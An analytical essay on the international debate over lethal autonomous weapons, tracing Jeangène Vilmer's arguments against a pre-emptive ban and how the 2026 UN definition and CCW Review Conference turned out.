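On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group adopted a report with its own description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had worked on the wording for three years. Sari (2026) quotes his draft, which describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" when no human operator intervenes. By the last day of the talks, the key words in the description were "is capable of".

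According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained just before the adoption that whether a system counts as a LAWS depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. He also said that a system counts as a LAWS if it decides which objects to attack within a category of targets, and he distinguished this from an attack in which the planners have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves.

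The description does not require a machine to learn, rewrite its rules or escape command. A Harop sent to find any radar in an area seems to qualify, and probably Phalanx in automatic mode, but not a drone that a pilot has locked onto one vehicle. In 2016 France wanted the Geneva recommendations to describe LAWS as fully autonomous, but it did not succeed. Ten years later, the UN text uses the broader meaning.

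A weapon can fit the description without being banned. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses the draft as it stood in August. That draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For other LAWS, it required human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequate predictability. It did not ban weapons that target people, although the ICRC and the Campaign both want such a ban. The clearest prohibition was therefore on unpredictable weapons, which Vilmer had said no army would use anyway.

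States also disagree about what they accepted, as the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026) suggests. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, put on record that it regards the definition as purely descriptive and that "control" does not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

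## A ban in advance, or rules for use?

Even if states agreed on a definition, they would have to choose between banning autonomous weapons in advance and setting rules for their use. In *Terminator Ethics* Vilmer wrote that a total ban in advance had no serious basis. He argued that the moral case for it depended on an undefined idea of dignity, that nobody could show the machines would break the law of war, and that the states able to build them would never agree. Human Rights Watch has answered all three arguments, which many lawyers and roboticists shared, but it was not replying to Vilmer in particular.

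### Does a machine violate the dignity of the people it kills?

Many opponents hold that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself, whatever the results. Philosophers call this a deontological view. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, wrote in 2013 that if it is wrong in principle to leave the decision to a machine, then nothing else can justify using one, however competent it is.

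Jeangène Vilmer, who judges acts by their consequences, replied that the opponents were assuming what they had to prove. He said they neither defined dignity nor explained how a machine violates it. He asked whether it matters who kills a lawful target, and whether the real killer isn't the person who programmed the machine. By 2016 he was calling dignity a dead end, where reason gives way to belief.

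Vilmer gives the example of Robert Sparrow, the philosopher he credited with the term "killer robots", whom he questioned at a conference in Toronto in March 2014. According to Vilmer, Sparrow did not defend the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but his position forced him to conclude that they were more humane than any strike by an autonomous weapon, because the bombers had human crews. Only Vilmer has reported this exchange, and he paraphrased Sparrow's answer.

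The conclusion does not follow from the view that killing by machine is always wrong, whatever Sparrow said in Toronto. Someone can think poisoning is always wrong without thinking that every shooting is better than every poisoning. Most deontologists would condemn the bombing of Hiroshima because the Americans killed civilians to pressure a government.

Sparrow set out his position at length in "Robots and Respect" (2016), in the same American journal that had published Vilmer's English version, though he did not present it as a reply. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we owe our enemies a kind of respect and must direct our attacks at them as persons. Bombing a city fails this standard, and Sparrow doubted that an army could meet it by sending out a machine to kill whoever it found. He also conceded that the case for autonomous weapons in some restricted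 settings was stronger than critics admitted, and that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. So he did explain what he meant, and more tentatively than Vilmer's footnote suggests.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine reduces people to data and cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that this violates their dignity whatever the outcome. This explains the violation but does not answer Vilmer's hardest question. In 2016 he wrote that somebody should have asked Heyns whether indiscriminate bombing by people was always preferable to precise bombing by a machine, even if the people killed far more civilians. Anyone who says that outcomes never matter has to answer yes.

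The argument from dignity also supports a narrower ban than the one the Campaign demanded in 2013, because it gives no reason to object to a machine that shoots down missiles. It is a much better argument for the Campaign's present call to ban systems that target people.

### The Arkin test

Vilmer took the legal objection more seriously. He thought roboticists exaggerated their ability to turn the law of war into software. A rule such as "if it is a civilian, don't shoot" is too simple, because a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting can be a lawful target, while a wounded soldier is not. Proportionality is even harder to program, because it depends on the strategic and political situation, which the machine has no information about.

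But people break the law of war too. Vilmer therefore adopted what the American philosopher George Lucas calls the "Arkin test", after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A robot passes if it can respect the law at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. Vilmer quoted the law professor Marco Sassòli, who said that a machine should be able to recognise the wounded as a human being could, not as God could. Vilmer suggested testing this by showing the machine videos of people's behaviour and comparing its judgements with humans'. He thought armies would have a duty to use a machine that passed, because they should not expose their soldiers to needless risk.

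The test makes sense for recognising a surrender. It is much harder to apply to proportionality, because the examiners would need to know the right answers, which Vilmer himself said lawyers argue about endlessly.

In its 2016 case for a pre-emptive ban, Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers read other people's intentions partly by identifying with them, and that compassion restrains soldiers from killing. Vilmer partly agreed. He wrote that a machine does not panic or take revenge, but that it also shows no mercy and would carry out a criminal order without question.

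In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch relied on the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience and could rule out even a weapon that passed the test. Vilmer read the clause only as a reminder to states that other rules still apply where no treaty does, and he did not think it could justify a ban.

Jeangène Vilmer relied instead on the legal review of new weapons under Article 36. A weapon that could not comply with the law would fail the review and never enter service. He had been less confident two years earlier, in *Robots létaux autonomes* (2012), where he pointed out that the United States had put missiles on its Predator surveillance drones after September 2001 without any such review. He added that nothing suggested Washington would give up a useful weapon because its legality was doubtful.

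### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the 1997 Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel mines as evidence that public pressure can produce a ban. Vilmer thought the comparison failed because mines had been killing civilians for decades and plainly could not distinguish them from soldiers, whereas autonomous weapons had not yet done anything.

He was right about mines, but blinding lasers are a better precedent for a ban in advance. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Vilmer acknowledged this, calling such a ban exceptional but not unique. Yet a page later he wrote that any attempt to base a ban on an unproven risk from weapons that did not yet exist was bound to fail. The laser ban is a counterexample, and it was agreed in the same forum where he was negotiating. In 2016 he wrote that previously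 banned weapons had existed for decades, which overlooks the lasers.

Jeangène Vilmer could have argued that blinding lasers were easier to ban. States knew what such a laser would do to a person, and they could outlaw it without giving up laser range-finders. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon. Human Rights Watch relied on the precedent of the laser ban in 2016 and 2018, and recalled that the ban's supporters had also appealed to the public conscience.

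Some opponents also invoke the precautionary principle. Vilmer answered that the principle can also count against a ban, because if the machines turned out to spare civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Since nobody could yet know, he saw no sufficient reason for a ban. This is an argument for waiting, and his 2012 essay clearly describes the problem with waiting. A technology's risks are hard to judge before anyone uses it, and once people do, it is probably too late to ban or limit it.

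### A tank in a school playground

Vilmer proposed a code of conduct instead of a ban, which he set out in 2014 and extended in 2016. One of his examples, a tank parked in a school playground, illustrates how the code would work.

A tank is a military object "by nature", like a fighter aircraft or an anti-aircraft battery. Vilmer wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking such objects, excluding things that become targets through their use or location, as an ambulance might. A machine looking for tanks does not have to tell civilians from soldiers. But if the tank is in a playground, the machine might recognise it and fail to notice the children. Vilmer wrote that the tank could stop being a lawful target because of where it stood. More exactly, it remains a military target, but an attack would be unlawful if it caused excessive harm to the children.

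Jeangène Vilmer proposed that armies use autonomous weapons at sea, in the air, in space or in deserts, where they are unlikely to hit civilians, and keep them out of towns. He noted that Britain had asked for a laser-guided version of its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan, so that a person would choose the target.

If the school stands alone on the edge of a desert, the machine should hold its fire when its identification is uncertain and refer the decision to its commanders. Vilmer saw that an enemy could exploit this rule by staging confusing situations to paralyse the machine. The rule also works only if the machine detects that something is unusual, and software built to find tanks may report with high confidence that it has found one.

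A human would also keep a veto, the power to switch off the firing function remotely. Vilmer distinguished this from supervision because nobody would have to watch the machine all the time. But someone who isn't watching won't know to use the veto if, for example, the weapon is near a playground. The veto also needs a radio link, and Vilmer admitted in 2016 that this was paradoxical, because one attraction of autonomy is that the weapon keeps working when an enemy jams the link.

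The 2016 version added time limits, a record of what the machine does, and legal training for operators. It also added a principle of "subsidiarity", under which armies may use autonomy only when a human cannot make the decision. In the example of the parked tank, a person would usually have time to decide, so the principle would rule out autonomy. Taken literally, it would confine autonomous weapons mostly to tasks for which people are too slow, such as stopping a salvo of missiles.

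The code is stricter than Vilmer's criticism of the campaigners suggests. Its limits on targets, places and duration resemble what many of them now want, and its rule about objects would stop machines from hunting individual people, although people inside a targeted object, such as a tank's crew, could still be killed. The main difference is that his code would not be legally binding. In 2016, Human Rights Watch objected to such limits in general, arguing that once the weapons are in the arsenal, an army that is losing will be tempted to ignore the limits, and that less scrupulous forces may acquire the weapons too.

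Vilmer had doubted such limits himself. In the 2012 essay he discussed the "kill box", an area outside which a robot may not attack, and objected that a column of refugees might pass close to the target after the robot had set off. He also wrote that year that keeping robots to purely military zones was difficult because modern wars mix civilians and fighters. In 2014 he returned to the refugee example and said the "simple" answer was to control the context in which the weapon operates. His later answer to the problem of mixed zones, to use robots at sea or in the desert, is sound but covers fewer wars.

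The essay was also harsher about robots that would behave "ethically". Jeangène Vilmer called belief in them "naive positivism", arguing that nobody could turn moral judgement into an algorithm, "today or tomorrow". His main example of a believer was Arkin. Two years later, Jeangène Vilmer adopted the standard named after Arkin.

In 2012 Jeangène Vilmer found no convincing answer to the question of who would be responsible for a robot's crimes. A commander who could not stop the robot would probably not be guilty, and a programmer would be guilty only if they had intended the crime. By 2014 he considered responsibility complicated but not impossible to establish, and listed the state, the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander as candidates. This list does not resolve the difficulties he had found in 2012 with blaming the commander or the programmer.

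He did not explain in 2014 why he had changed his mind. He had joined the foreign ministry in the meantime, though there is no evidence that this was the reason. He still believed, as he had written in the 2012 essay, that the states producing these weapons would never accept a ban.

### Would the powerful states agree?

Jeangène Vilmer opposed a ban on practical grounds. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and he thought the greatest threat probably came from armed groups. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and a ban could also hold back useful civilian robots. Worst of all, a ban that states ignored would weaken the law. The Ottawa landmine treaty gives this worry some support, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

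In 2016 Vilmer counted 14 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban, among them Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. None could build the weapons, and he expected opposition to a ban to grow as more states gained that ability. He predicted that the expert group would produce a non-binding "Geneva Document" of good practices, like the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies. He also favoured this outcome, and had proposed the model in an internal ministry note in July 2014.

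At first the talks went roughly as he expected. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles, which state among other things that humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. The principles have no legal force and are much less detailed than his code. In December 2021 the members failed to reach consensus on anything more, and he soon called the ban illusory.

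Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Vilmer had warned France in 2016 to watch for such moves. But when the assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, France was among the 152 states in favour. Another resolution received 166 votes in December 2024. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a third in the assembly's disarmament committee, but this time the United States voted against. Voting for these resolutions did not commit a state to a treaty.

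The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Halfway through, the Campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The American argument was close to Vilmer's. As *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026) summarises it, a binding treaty would leave the field open to adversaries who ignored it.

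*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

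The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch found the result disappointing, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

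Vilmer was right that the CCW would not produce a ban and that the strongest military powers would be the main obstacle. But the camp he expected to stay small now includes most of the CCW's 128 members. The comparison is not exact, because the 14 states in that camp in 2016 wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the 98 in it now want a binding instrument, which could permit many weapons under conditions. His Geneva Document does not exist either. The new instrument may yet resemble it, but Russia's objections in November suggest that even a non-binding text will be hard to agree on if it contains real limits.

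The Campaign now seeks a treaty of prohibitions and limits, though it still talks of a ban. It describes its policy on its website as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force", while its petition asks for "a treaty banning killer robots". Human Rights Watch's *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026), published four days before the conference, calls for a "global treaty" in its title.

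France has moved some way in the same direction. In 2022 it joined several other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate the rest. It was not one of the seven states behind the November proposal. In May 2026 members of the National Assembly put forward a resolution in favour of a binding treaty and a common European position. The parliamentary report on the resolution, quoted in Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), describes an autonomous system as one that can decide how to act and may even set its own mission. This is close to the narrow French definition Vilmer had defended, although the resolution supports a treaty he thought unattainable.
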